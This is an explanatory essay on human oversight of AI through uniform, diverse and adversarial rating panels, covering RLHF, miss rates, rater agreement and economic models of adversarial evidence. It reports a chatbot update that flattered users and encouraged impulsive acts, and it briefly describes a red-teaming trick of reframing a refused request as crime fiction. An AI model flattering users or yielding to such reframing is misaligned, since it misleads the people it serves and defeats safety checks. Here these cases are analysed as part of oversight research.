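# Adversarial and ideologically diverse human panels for overseeing AI behaviour

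## What human overseers of AI do and how panels differ

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, an agreed criterion or the law calls for it. The European Union's AI Act requires this kind of oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by predicting the likely next words.

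Any single overseer gets tired and has blind spots, so organisations often use several. Such a group is a panel, even if its members never meet. Members of a uniform panel share a background, outlook or training. Members of a diverse panel differ in background or ideology but have no duty to oppose one another. Members of an adversarial panel have opposed interests, or the organiser has told them to take opposed sides. All three kinds of panel look for failures, meaning AI behaviour that breaks a stated standard or causes harm.

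### Rating, attacking and reviewing

In some tasks, a rater compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply wishes them strength from their faith, and the other reminds them that healing takes time. Reasonable people will differ over which is better. In other tasks, the rater sees one reply and marks it as harmful or acceptable. Some raters go by their own judgement, while policy raters apply one written standard. *On "Preferences" and Preference Data* (Lambert) reports that the standard for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ran to pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless.

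Red teams attack a model to find its failures. A red teamer might ask a model how to poison a neighbour's dog, get a refusal, and then ask for a scene in a crime novel in which a character explains the method. If the model answers, the red teamer has found a failure before the public did. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, class this as preventative oversight, but add that it prevents nothing unless somebody fixes or watches for what the team found. Unlike raters, red teamers choose what to ask, so the make-up of a red team can affect which failures anyone sees.

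Boards review a system as a whole and decide what it may be used for. Gaube and colleagues sketch a hospital where an AI tool looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist overrides the tool on a single patient's scan. A safety officer looks at the pattern of errors over many patients, and a governance committee then restricts the tool to certain patient groups. (Several organisations have set up boards with deliberately mixed membership, and their record comes later.)

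These jobs can conflict, as they did in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of them identified flattery as the problem. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and no launch test checked for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout. A more varied group of testers might have identified the problem sooner, but it is hard to be sure that the staff would have listened.

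### How ratings change a model

Developers also train models on human judgements of which output is better, known as preference data, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks the method into four steps. First, raters rank several possible replies. Second, where more than one rater judged the same reply, the developer combines their judgements, for instance by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to build a second model, the reward model, which can score any reply. Fourth, the developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. The chatbot then does more of what the raters tended to favour, including on questions that no rater saw.

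The scores usually come from a statistical rule known as the Bradley–Terry model, which Lambert describes as the backbone of reward modelling. It relates the gap between two replies' scores to the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, about 73% when they differ by one point, and about 88% when they differ by two. If a panel splits evenly between the religious and secular replies to the grieving user, a single pair of scores can only record a tie, and doesn't show that both halves felt strongly.

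Human ratings reflect what raters like as well as their judgement of quality. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in the April update, and it believes that the update's combined changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, describe a shift since 2024 towards rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. AI systems now also supply some of the comparisons, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. A small contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, and developers typically discard much of the early batches.

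### Misses, false alarms and agreement

A panel's miss rate is the share of failures it does not flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs it flags. For example, if 50 of 1,000 replies are failures, a panel that flags 40 of the failures and 95 of the 950 acceptable replies has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

A panel can easily reduce its missed errors by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. If it flags every output, for example, it misses no errors. For this reason *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people check AI-assisted work, warns that scoring only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) distinguish sensitivity from response bias using signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people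 pick out a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell an error from a correct output, and response bias is how readily the person reports an error on given evidence.

The standard measure of sensitivity, d′, converts the share of failures caught and the false alarm rate into positions on the normal (bell) curve, then subtracts the second from the first. The panel above caught 80% of failures at a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 2.1. A panel that caught 90% at a false alarm rate of 20% would have about the same d′. It would miss half as many failures, but only because its members were quicker to object, not because they were better at telling good replies from bad. On the same 1,000 replies, it would catch five more failures and wrongly flag 95 more acceptable replies. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed failure does. Anyone who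 reports that a mixed panel "found more problems" should also report its false alarm rate.

Many studies of raters report neither rate. They report inter-rater agreement, which is how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines as

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

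Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge four replies. Both mark the first as unsafe, only Ana marks the second as unsafe, and both mark the third and fourth as safe. They disagree on one reply in four, so the observed disagreement is 0.25. The disagreement expected by chance is the probability that two of their eight marks, drawn at random, differ. Three marks are "unsafe" and five are "safe", so this probability is (2 × 3 × 5) ÷ (8 × 7), or about 0.536. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.25 ÷ 0.536, or about 0.53.

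Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score sharply. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two observers agree on six items out of ten, but alpha is only 0.095 because most of their marks fall in the same category and they would often have matched by luck. The same can happen with safety ratings when most outputs are harmless. *RedactionBench* (2026), a benchmark for removing sensitive text from documents, uses alpha because most of the text needs no removal, so a labeller who marked nearly everything "safe" would otherwise look reliable.

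High agreement does not prove a low miss rate. Suppose the first two replies in the example really are failures, so Ana caught both and Ben caught only the first. If a second rater identical to Ben replaced Ana, the two raters would agree on everything and alpha would rise to 1, but both would pass the second failure. Ana and Ben would have caught it, provided one flag is enough to hold a reply back (other rules for combining flags come later).

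Low agreement also does not show that a panel holds several real points of view. Some raters are careless, or have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether an output was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Before attributing a disagreement to diversity, one would want to know that the same people would give the same answers if asked again a week later.

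A harder problem is that someone has to define what counts as a failure. Langer, Baum and Schlicker point out that nobody can count unfair outputs without first choosing a standard of fairness. Coyne distinguishes three possible roles for raters: extending the developer's own judgement to new cases, giving evidence about some fact, or exercising authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how the system should behave. Agreement among raters is a sensible check on quality in the first two roles, but it makes little sense when raters represent a divided public, because the division is part of what they are supposed to convey. If the panel's own vote defines the standard, the panel cannot miss a failure, so a real test needs a standard from another source.

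### Background, ideology and interest

People who call for "diverse" oversight can mean different things. The easiest mixture to arrange is demographic, with members who differ in age, sex, ethnicity, nationality or language. The hope is that they have encountered different harms. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Motahhare Eslami of Carnegie Mellon University argues that formal audits often miss harms to marginalised communities, and that ordinary users find some of them.

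A panel is ideologically mixed when its members hold different beliefs about morality, religion and politics. This kind of mixture overlaps with differences in background less than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, asking them to choose among chatbot replies that leaned towards different values. The researchers scored the choices on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from physical and economic security to self-expression. In every country the scores clustered around the middle, but a substantial share of people fell in each of the four corners formed by the two scales. A panel with one member from each country could therefore consist of five people who all favour secular values and self-expression.

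The same study found that in 60 to 80% of cases, none of four replies sampled from a model leaned towards tradition or security. Even on a carefully recruited panel, a believer and an atheist will have little to disagree about if all four replies they compare are secular.

Panel members can differ in interest, meaning what they stand to gain or lose from the verdict. Two people who share a religion, a party and a home town can still want opposite outcomes, as neighbours in a boundary dispute do. It matters whether the opposition is real or assigned. Real opponents want different results before anyone invites them, and they may bring knowledge that nobody else has. A person with an assigned side argues that a reply is unsafe because the organiser said to. Assigned sides are easy to arrange for any topic, including topics with no natural opponents, but the person may have no motive beyond the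 instructions. A developer's own red teamer falls in between, with instructions to break the model but a salary from the company that wants to sell it. A bonus for each failure found would give the red teamer some real interest in breaking it.

Some natural opponents already exist in AI, such as rival developers. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results (OpenAI, 2025). A rival has the skill to find failures and something to gain from publicising them, but it may also exaggerate. Two firms that test each other at the same time also have some reason to be lenient.

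A less obvious difference is between chatbot users and the other people its advice affects. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model that the researchers had set either to take the user's side or not. Those who got the flattering version came away more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, but they rated its replies about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most users also chose a flattering AI over more balanced ones, because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood. A panel of users would tend to approve such replies. The other person in the quarrel, who wasn't asked about the replies, would have good reason to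 flag them.

Rival political camps may also want a model to answer differently on immigration or taxes, and an answer that seems neutral to one camp can be the other's main example of bias. Ideology and interest are hard to separate here because the answers reach voters.

A fair comparison of panels also holds the budget fixed. Five raters of mixed politics will probably catch more problems than one rater working alone, but so might five raters who think alike. If members of a mixed panel cost more to find or take longer to reach a verdict, the same money would buy a larger uniform panel, or more hours from it. The comparison therefore needs to show which type of panel, uniform, diverse or adversarial, has the lowest miss rate at equal cost, and at what false alarm rate.

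## The case for setting opposed interests against each other

Courts in the United States use an adversarial procedure. Lawyers for each side gather and present the evidence that helps their client, and a judge or jury who took no part in gathering it decides the case. Much of continental Europe uses an inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge, or people serving the judge, gather most of the evidence. American lawyers have long argued that partisans uncover more of the truth, and since the 1980s economists have worked out when this should be true. Little of the economists' reasoning is specific to courts, so it could also apply to a panel that reviews an AI system.

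### The lawyers' claim

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller defended adversarial hearings mainly because of how judges think. Early in a case, he argued, the evidence seems to form a familiar pattern, and the judge labels the case accordingly before hearing the rest. This can happen even to a diligent and unprejudiced judge. Judges need some tentative theory of the case to tell which testimony is relevant, but the theory sticks, and they then pay less attention to whatever contradicts it. Fuller thought only a presentation by committed opponents could counter this tendency "to judge too swiftly in terms of the familiar". A joint conference of the American Bar Association and the country's law schools adopted the argument in 1958.

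The law professor Monroe Freedman also argues, in *Our Constitutionalized Adversary System* (1998), that a lawyer who will lose unless a missing witness is found has more reason to look than a neutral investigator with other cases waiting. He cites a study of German civil courts by Benjamin Kaplan, who found the judges' search for facts "neither broad nor vigorous". He also cites research on criminal procedure in France, Italy and Germany, where examining magistrates are supposed to direct the investigation but mostly rely on a file compiled by the police. Bostjan Zupancic, who clerked for investigating magistrates in Ljubljana, wrote that a person who opens a file containing only a police report and a prosecutor's request cannot help being partial.

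A board that reviews an AI model could easily end up in the magistrate's position. If it has little to go on except the developer's safety report, it will start from the developer's view of the model, and Fuller's argument suggests that it will hold on to that view.

Freedman also describes how the prospect of a challenge in court can improve the evidence gathered before trial. In one American community, defence lawyers in drug cases kept pointing out that the prosecution had only one police officer's word. After four acquittals, the police began to back up their evidence with hidden transmitters and marked money. A developer that expects opponents to examine its safety tests might likewise run and record them more carefully.

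This evidence comes mostly from lawyers describing a system they know and like, and Kaplan's study dates from 1960. Psychologists have tested some of the claims in the laboratory, and their results are discussed later. Freedman also values the adversary procedure because it protects an accused person's dignity and rights against the state, which has no obvious counterpart in reviewing a chatbot's answers. The economic argument is easier to apply to such reviews because it deals only with who finds and discloses what information.

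### Each side discloses what the other hides

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts (1986) studied interested parties who can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Their central result, as Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, is that the whole truth is revealed if, whatever it is, at least one party wants it known. Suppose a chatbot refused to help with a fraud in ten test conversations and helped in an eleventh. The developer would like to show only the ten refusals, but a rival with access to the same tests will show the eleventh conversation.

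A shrewd decision-maker may not need the rival. If the developer publishes results on fraud and weapons but none on self-harm, she can assume that the self-harm results are bad, and a developer with decent results will publish them to avoid that inference. But many decision-makers are less shrewd and learn only what somebody shows them. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) explains that, in Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, these are the decision-makers who benefit from hearing several parties with conflicting interests. Even a shrewd one can struggle if she doesn't know whether the developer ran the self-harm tests, since a developer with bad results can pretend to have none.

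Much of the evidence about AI models suits this theory quite well, because anyone with access to a model can rerun a prompt and see whether it produces the reported answer. Models often answer the same prompt differently, so people need many runs to check a claim about how often one fails, but they can still check it. Claims about whether an answer would harm anyone, or about what users want, are much harder to verify.

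The other condition, that somebody wants each fact known, can also fail. Peter Brett, a critic of the adversary procedure whom Freedman answers, thought its great weakness was that a judge hears only what the parties choose to present, while an inquisitorial judge can look for evidence that neither side wants known. If a chatbot flatters a user about a quarrel, a reviewer for the developer and a reviewer for the users might both be happy with its answer, and neither would mention the other person in the quarrel. Freedman replies that a judge who can investigate anything can also choose to pursue only the most promising lead. American procedure also allows more than two sides. In a car crash case, the driver, the mechanic, the carmaker and the brake supplier can each appear and blame someone else. An AI panel could add members in the same way, but somebody would first have to notice who was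 missing.

### Why one investigator does not search both sides

Milgrom and Roberts assume that the parties already have their evidence. In practice somebody has to find it, and an employer can't easily observe how much effort they put into searching. Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999) asked how to pay for the search. In the version of their model that Beniers and colleagues set out, a decision-maker can choose policy A, policy B or the status quo. She chooses a policy if she has evidence for that policy alone, and keeps the status quo if she has evidence for both or neither. She can't write a contract that pays for good evidence, because an outsider couldn't verify it, so she has to pay according to the decision.

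If a single investigator earns a bonus for changing the decision and finds evidence for both A and B, the two cancel, the status quo survives, and she earns no more than if she had not investigated. Dewatripont and Tirole's solution is to hire one advocate for each side. Governments do something similar when they draw up a budget. Spending ministries look for reasons to spend more, the finance ministry looks for reasons to cut, and somebody else decides.

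Suppose users report that a chatbot gives exact doses of strong painkillers. While the company investigates, it allows the behaviour only in a small trial. It will remove the behaviour if it sees evidence of a failure and no good defence, and clear it for everyone if it sees a good defence and no evidence of a failure. Otherwise the trial continues. Each search, one for evidence of a failure and one for a good defence, takes a reviewer a day, which she values at $240, and has a 40% chance of success whatever the other search finds.

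The company could hire two reviewers and promise one $1,000 if the company confirms a failure and the other $1,000 if it clears the behaviour. Each wins if she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. Her expected pay is therefore $240, which just covers the cost of her day, and the company gets both searches for an average of $480. In general, the bonus has to be K ÷ [x(1 − x)], where K is the cost of a search and x is its chance of success.

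Suppose the company hires one reviewer and promises her $1,000 for either change. If she searches only one side, she wins 40% of the time and makes an average profit of $160. If she searches both, she wins when exactly one search succeeds, which happens 48% of the time. The second search costs her $240 but raises her expected pay by only $80, so she skips it. The company would have to raise the bonus to $3,000 to make the second search worth a day's work, and it would then pay an average of $1,440 for the same two searches. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would not raise her chance of winning, so no bonus would be large enough.

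Even this is generous to the single reviewer, because it assumes that she commits to both searches in advance. If she finds a failure on Monday, she stands to receive $3,000, and by searching on Tuesday she could only lose it. The company cannot solve this by paying her when the trial continues. To keep her searching after Monday's success, it would have to pay her the most when the trial continues, and she could then earn that amount by doing nothing.

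Searching for evidence on only one side leads to wrong decisions. Suppose that half of 100 such reports involve a real failure, that half (independently) have a good defence, and that a search finds what is there four times in five. A single reviewer who looks only for failures will get 40 behaviours removed, including 20 that had a good defence nobody looked for. If she looks only for defences, which pays her just as well, the company will clear 40 behaviours, including 20 that involve a real failure. With one reviewer searching for each, the company removes 24 behaviours and clears 24. Only four of the removed behaviours had a good defence that the search missed, and only four of the cleared ones involved a real failure that it missed.

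If the company can see how hard people work, it could pay one reviewer a flat $480 to search both sides and would need no opponent. Red teaming leaves a record of every prompt, so a manager can count the attempts, although judging their quality is harder. Many reviewers would also search both sides out of conscience. That weakens the argument about pay, but it doesn't address Fuller's concern, which applied to conscientious people too.

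Another difficulty arises when the two reviewers have several days and can see each other's results. If one finds a failure on the first day, the other can no longer get the behaviour cleared. She can at most keep the trial going, which earns her nothing, so she stops searching. Beniers and colleagues show that the company must then also pay for keeping the trial going, which sometimes rewards people who have found nothing. They suggest having the reviewers work in turn. In the painkiller example, one reviewer looks for a failure first. If she finds one, the company offers the other $600 to keep the trial going, and if she doesn't, it offers the other $600 to get the behaviour cleared. Either offer is worth $240 on average, exactly the cost of the search. Working in turn slows the decision, or reduces the amount of searching if the deadline is fixed.

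### When neither side can prove its case

*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares two opposed parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone and is, on average, as well informed as they are. The opposed parties still do better, so their advantage does not come only from working harder. Shin attributes it to the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

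Suppose an arbitrator must judge flagged behaviours, half of which are harmful. The developer can prove that an acceptable behaviour is acceptable 90% of the time, and an outside critic can prove that a harmful one is harmful 50% of the time. Neither will produce evidence against its own side. Half of the harmful behaviours and a tenth of the acceptable ones therefore go unproven, so an unproven behaviour is harmful five times in six. The arbitrator should put the burden of proof on the developer and rule against it in these cases. She then catches every harmful behaviour and wrongly rules against 10% of the acceptable ones.

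By contrast, an arbitrator who investigates alone might find proof 70% of the time, whatever the truth is. She learns nothing from a failed search, because it is equally likely either way. She can avoid every miss by condemning in every case she can't resolve, but her false alarm rate will then be 30%.

In this example the whole gain comes from the developer's better access to the facts. If the developer and the critic each succeeded 70% of the time, the arbitrator would do just as well alone. AI developers usually know far more about their models than outsiders, which is a reason to make them prove that a flagged behaviour is acceptable. But the arbitrator needs a rough idea of how often an honest developer could produce the proof. A small company without a testing team may be unable to prove that its model's behaviour is acceptable even when it is, and the rule would penalise it for being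 small.

Unequal resources also cause problems on the critic's side. A critic who can't afford to run tests may still be able to question the people who did. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) models a plaintiff who can search for evidence and a defendant who can't, but who can cross-examine. The questions sometimes expose a plaintiff who is hiding something, and sometimes make an honest one look dishonest. For any given evidence, cross-examination alone shifts some of the risk of error from the defendant to the plaintiff without changing the total. It also gives the plaintiff less reason to search, so the court gets less evidence and makes more mistakes. If the plaintiff's own lawyer can then ask further questions to counter the cross-examination, the court makes fewer errors on the evidence it has, but the plaintiff still has less reason to search. A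 panel member who only criticises the developer's tests is therefore a poor substitute for one who can run some.

### Exaggeration, avoidance and collusion

In the models described so far, nobody can fake evidence. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) drops that restriction. The plaintiff and defendant both know the true size of a claim, while the arbiter knows only the average for such claims. Testifying has a fixed cost, and distortion costs extra because experts charge more the further they stray from the truth. This extra cost is half the square of the distortion, so small distortions cost little, but doubling a distortion quadruples its cost.

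In equilibrium, the two parties never both testify. Suppose the average claim is 10 and the fixed cost of testifying is 2. If the true value is between 8 and 12, neither party testifies because it isn't worth the cost, and the arbiter awards 10, which is usually slightly wrong. If the true value is above 12, only the plaintiff testifies, and if it is below 8, only the defendant does. A plaintiff with a true claim of about 13.1 will ask for 14, but the arbiter expects the exaggeration, corrects for it and awards 13.1. So if only one member of an adversarial panel speaks up about a case, the other hasn't necessarily neglected it.

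The exaggeration still costs money, even though it fools nobody. Emons and Fluet cite the economist Gordon Tullock, who complained that adversaries duplicate each other's work and spend too much on misleading information. They compare their adversary procedure with one in which the arbiter decides whether to hear neither party, one or both. Giving the arbiter this choice works better when she cares very little about wrong decisions, because she can save everyone the expense. It also works better when she cares a great deal, because she can compel testimony in the middling cases where the parties would have stayed silent. The adversary procedure can do better in between. Under this model, a chair who can summon witnesses is therefore the better choice for AI failures that could kill people. The witnesses are still interested parties, so this is a reason to let the chair decide when they speak,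 not to remove opponents from the panel.

Opponents may also avoid each other's subjects. In *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying*, Lefebvre and Martimort (2026) consider lobbies that choose which questions to investigate and can withhold unwelcome answers. For example, suppose a safety group wants strict rules for AI, an industry group wants loose ones, and an official thinks there is a 50% chance that self-harm advice calls for a strict rule. If only the safety group studies the subject, with a 60% chance of learning the truth, and then reports nothing, the official suspects that it is hiding evidence against a strict rule, and her estimate falls to about 29%. If the industry group also studies the subject, with the same chance of success, and neither group reports anything, the two silences offset each other and her estimate stays at 50%.

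A group that has a subject to itself loses more if it finds nothing, so it searches harder. Lefebvre and Martimort find that lobbies settle on separate subjects for this reason, even though they would all prefer to share one, which takes less effort. On a panel, the critic might study self-harm while the developer's representative studied coding. Both would work hard, but neither could disclose what the other was hiding. An organiser could assign them the same cases, but would then need another way to keep them searching.

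Whether the decision-maker can tie experts' pay to the outcome explains much of the disagreement among these economists. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, note that Dewatripont and Tirole's decision-maker can commit to such payments, and study what happens when she can't. According to Lefebvre and Martimort, this analysis shows that adding experts without that commitment can reduce the incentive to search, and can even leave the decision-maker worse off. The case for using opposed experts is thus stronger for a panel whose organiser writes the contracts than for a public consultation, where rival groups have their own motives and budgets.

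Contracts are of little use if the opponents collude. In the painkiller example, the reviewer who is supposed to defend the behaviour could agree not to search for evidence. Her partner would then win 40% of the time instead of 24%, and the two could split an average profit of $160. The company would believe it had heard both sides when only one had been searched. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) offers a partial remedy, which is to consult parties with opposed interests one after another, in public. Of all the ways to consult people who might manipulate information, only this one is efficient, resistant to collusion and as simple as possible. A public hearing would make it easier to notice a defender who had nothing to say, though it can't show whether she looked.

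People can also disagree about the facts without having anything to gain from the verdict. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) describes an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision-maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. The further apart their opinions are, the harder the adviser searches for evidence, partly hoping to persuade the decision-maker and partly fearing that she will fall back on her own prejudice if no evidence arrives. But the adviser also reveals less of the evidence found. A believer and an atheist who both want a chatbot to comfort the bereaved might each search hard for conversations that support their own view of how to do it, and leave out some that don't.

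## The case for raters of many outlooks and the case for one written standard

People with no stake in a verdict can still notice different things in the same output. Lora Aroyo of Google DeepMind and other researchers argue for mixed panels for this reason. They call their aim pluralistic alignment, meaning AI that takes account of many, often conflicting, human values. Others prefer to write a rule and train people to apply it, as social media companies do to moderate posts.

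### Shared blind spots

In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) rejected the assumption that every item has one correct label. They asked people how two medical terms in a sentence were related. One sentence was about the use of DDT during the Second World War, when antibiotics were scarce, against the insects that carry typhus. Some raters took it to mean that antibiotics treat typhus, and others that they prevent it. When a sentence stated plainly that antibiotics are the first treatment for typhus, the raters all agreed. Their disagreement over the wartime sentence showed that it was vague, which a single label would have hidden.

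Medical experts did not give significantly better labels than the crowd, and they got one sentence wrong that the crowd got right. The sentence mentioned the first doctor to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. The experts marked it as stating that one causes the other because they knew this to be true, so a panel made up only of doctors would have agreed on the wrong answer. The untrained raters read the sentence literally and marked nothing.

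In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) apply similar reasoning to chatbots. They describe safety as "socially and culturally situated", so whether a reply harms anyone depends partly on who reads it. Five raters who have never heard a particular ethnic insult may all approve a joke that relies on it.

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, looked for such blind spots in five policy raters' judgments of 1,000 AI-generated images. They recruited 637 people, spread evenly over 30 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity, and treated the recruits' most common score for each image as correct. By that measure, the policy raters missed a large share of the biased images but fewer of the violent and sexual ones, where cultural knowledge probably matters less.

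This evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers deliberately favoured images that divided the policy raters, so the gap on ordinary images is probably smaller. The mixed raters' vote was the standard for judging misses, so they could not miss anything. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, and their misses might come from the written policy they were applying.

Agreement can also come from the way clients pay raters. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling. It found that workers on online platforms often fear losing pay if they depart from the client's instructions, so they put the client's values ahead of their own judgement. A panel with members from thirty countries could still return one opinion if each member loses money by dissenting.

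Raters with different blind spots can catch more failures together than individually better raters who share the same ones. Suppose three raters each catch 80% of failures, but share a background and miss the same 20%. Together they still catch only 80%. If three weaker raters each catch 60% and their misses are unrelated, all three will miss the same failure only 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% of the time. The weaker group then catches about 94%, if one flag is enough to hold an output back.

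### Can a mixed group beat an abler one?

The best-known mathematical version of this idea is in Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their problem solvers are simple computer programs that search a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random score between 0 and 100, for the highest score. Every solver has three step lengths. If these are 1, 4 and 11, it checks the point one place ahead, then four, then eleven. It moves whenever it finds a higher score and stops when none of its steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, and the group stops only when no member can improve on the result.

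Hong and Page ranked all 1,320 solvers with steps of up to 12 places. In a typical run, the ten best averaged 87.1 when they worked alone, and ten picked at random averaged 85.6. But when they worked in groups, the random ten did better, averaging 94.5 over 50 trials compared with 92.6 for the best ten. The best solvers tended to use the same steps, so where one got stuck, the others often did too. With groups of 20, the gap shrank to less than one point because a larger group of the best is more varied.

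They also proved a theorem, which has four conditions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse solution.
- No solver finds the best solution from every starting point.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can find an improvement.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Under these conditions, for some group and pool sizes, a randomly drawn group is certain to do better than an equally large group of the pool's best members.

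The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, called the theorem incorrect as stated and trivial once corrected. It can fail if two solutions have the same score, because a solver can then move without improving anything. Without ties, she argued, the conclusion is already contained in the conditions. Suppose there are six solvers, one for each face of a die. A group chosen by 50 rolls will almost certainly include all six, which together always find the best solution. A group made up of the 50 best results from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be 50 copies of the single best solver, which sometimes fails. The extra copies don't help, just as ten copies of one house-painting program would all paint the same wall. Job applicants aren't identical copies, so Thompson concluded that the theorem does not apply to hiring.

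Thompson also reran the simulation with groups whose members were as different as possible. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributed the original result to randomness. Hong and Page's measure of diversity compares two solvers' lists of steps position by position and counts the mismatches, so solvers with the same three steps in a different order can count as completely different. Thompson pointed out that one could equally call this measure hostility and conclude that a team should consist of people who dislike each other.

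Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, defend part of the result. A condition about ties repairs the theorem, and in their own 1,000 runs, nine random solvers beat the nine best 97.6% of the time. They add that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones. But they object to treating the best solvers as experts. Because the scores are random, a solver that does well on one circle does so by luck and has no advantage on the next. When they gave neighbouring points similar scores, so that skill carried over between problems, groups of experts typically won. Another replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, found no reliable evidence in these models of when diversity beats ability.

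In some safety work, skill clearly carries over from one case to the next. A pharmacist who can judge one answer about painkillers can probably judge another. But knowing one region's insults is little help in recognising another's, so a mixed panel has a better chance of identifying insults.

The model also leaves out two features of safety rating. Its solvers all agree about which of two solutions is better, while raters with different values may not. The model also has no false alarms, because no solver ever mistakes a worse solution for a better one. Suppose that each of the six raters in the earlier example wrongly flags 10% of acceptable outputs. If the three similar raters flag the same ones, their panel's false alarm rate stays at 10%. If the mixed raters' false alarms are unrelated, their panel's rate rises to 27%, and the two panels distinguish acceptable from unacceptable outputs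 about equally well, with a d′ of about 2.1 each. On 1,000 replies with 50 failures, the mixed panel would catch seven more failures and wrongly flag 162 more acceptable replies. In this example, the mixed panel is the better judge only if its members' false alarms overlap.

Hong and Page wrote about differences in how people approach a problem, not differences in age or nationality, and they warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier research reporting that raters' moral values and individual habits predict their safety verdicts better than broad demographic groups do. But values are costly to measure, so demographics remain a useful substitute.

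### One written standard

Someone who favours a single written standard can accept that people's values differ and still want raters to flag a reply as unsafe only when it breaks a particular rule. The developer then knows what went wrong, and anyone with a copy of the rules can check the flag. If a rater flags a reply because she dislikes it, the developer may not know what to change, and the next rater may dislike the opposite.

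Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two ways of collecting verdicts. In descriptive annotation, the organiser invites raters to use their own judgement, and the results can be read like a survey of what people believe. In prescriptive annotation, the organiser writes one belief into guidelines and asks every rater to apply it. They consider neither approach better in general, but they argue that a project that doesn't choose between them ends up with data that neither clearly record people's beliefs nor consistently reflect one rule.

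In one experiment, three groups of 20 people judged the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group judged whether they personally found each post hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. On Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure similar to alpha, agreement was 0.20 for personal judgement, 0.78 with detailed guidelines and 0.15 with the short definition. The short definition evidently left people to apply their own views. The experiment measured only consistency, so the group with detailed guidelines may not have been better at recognising hate speech.

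A detailed standard also makes errors easier to find. If two raters applying it disagree, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are inadequate, and a supervisor can work out which. A supervisor may have nothing to correct if the raters were instead asked what they personally find hateful.

Rating against a written policy also takes fewer raters per item. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of a population's beliefs takes dozens, if not hundreds, of raters per item. Rastogi and colleagues collected about 32 ratings per image and paid each person $22.50 to rate about 50 images, or roughly $14 an image. Five policy raters would cost as much only if they earned nearly $3 a rating, although their employer must also pay for training and for writing the guidelines.

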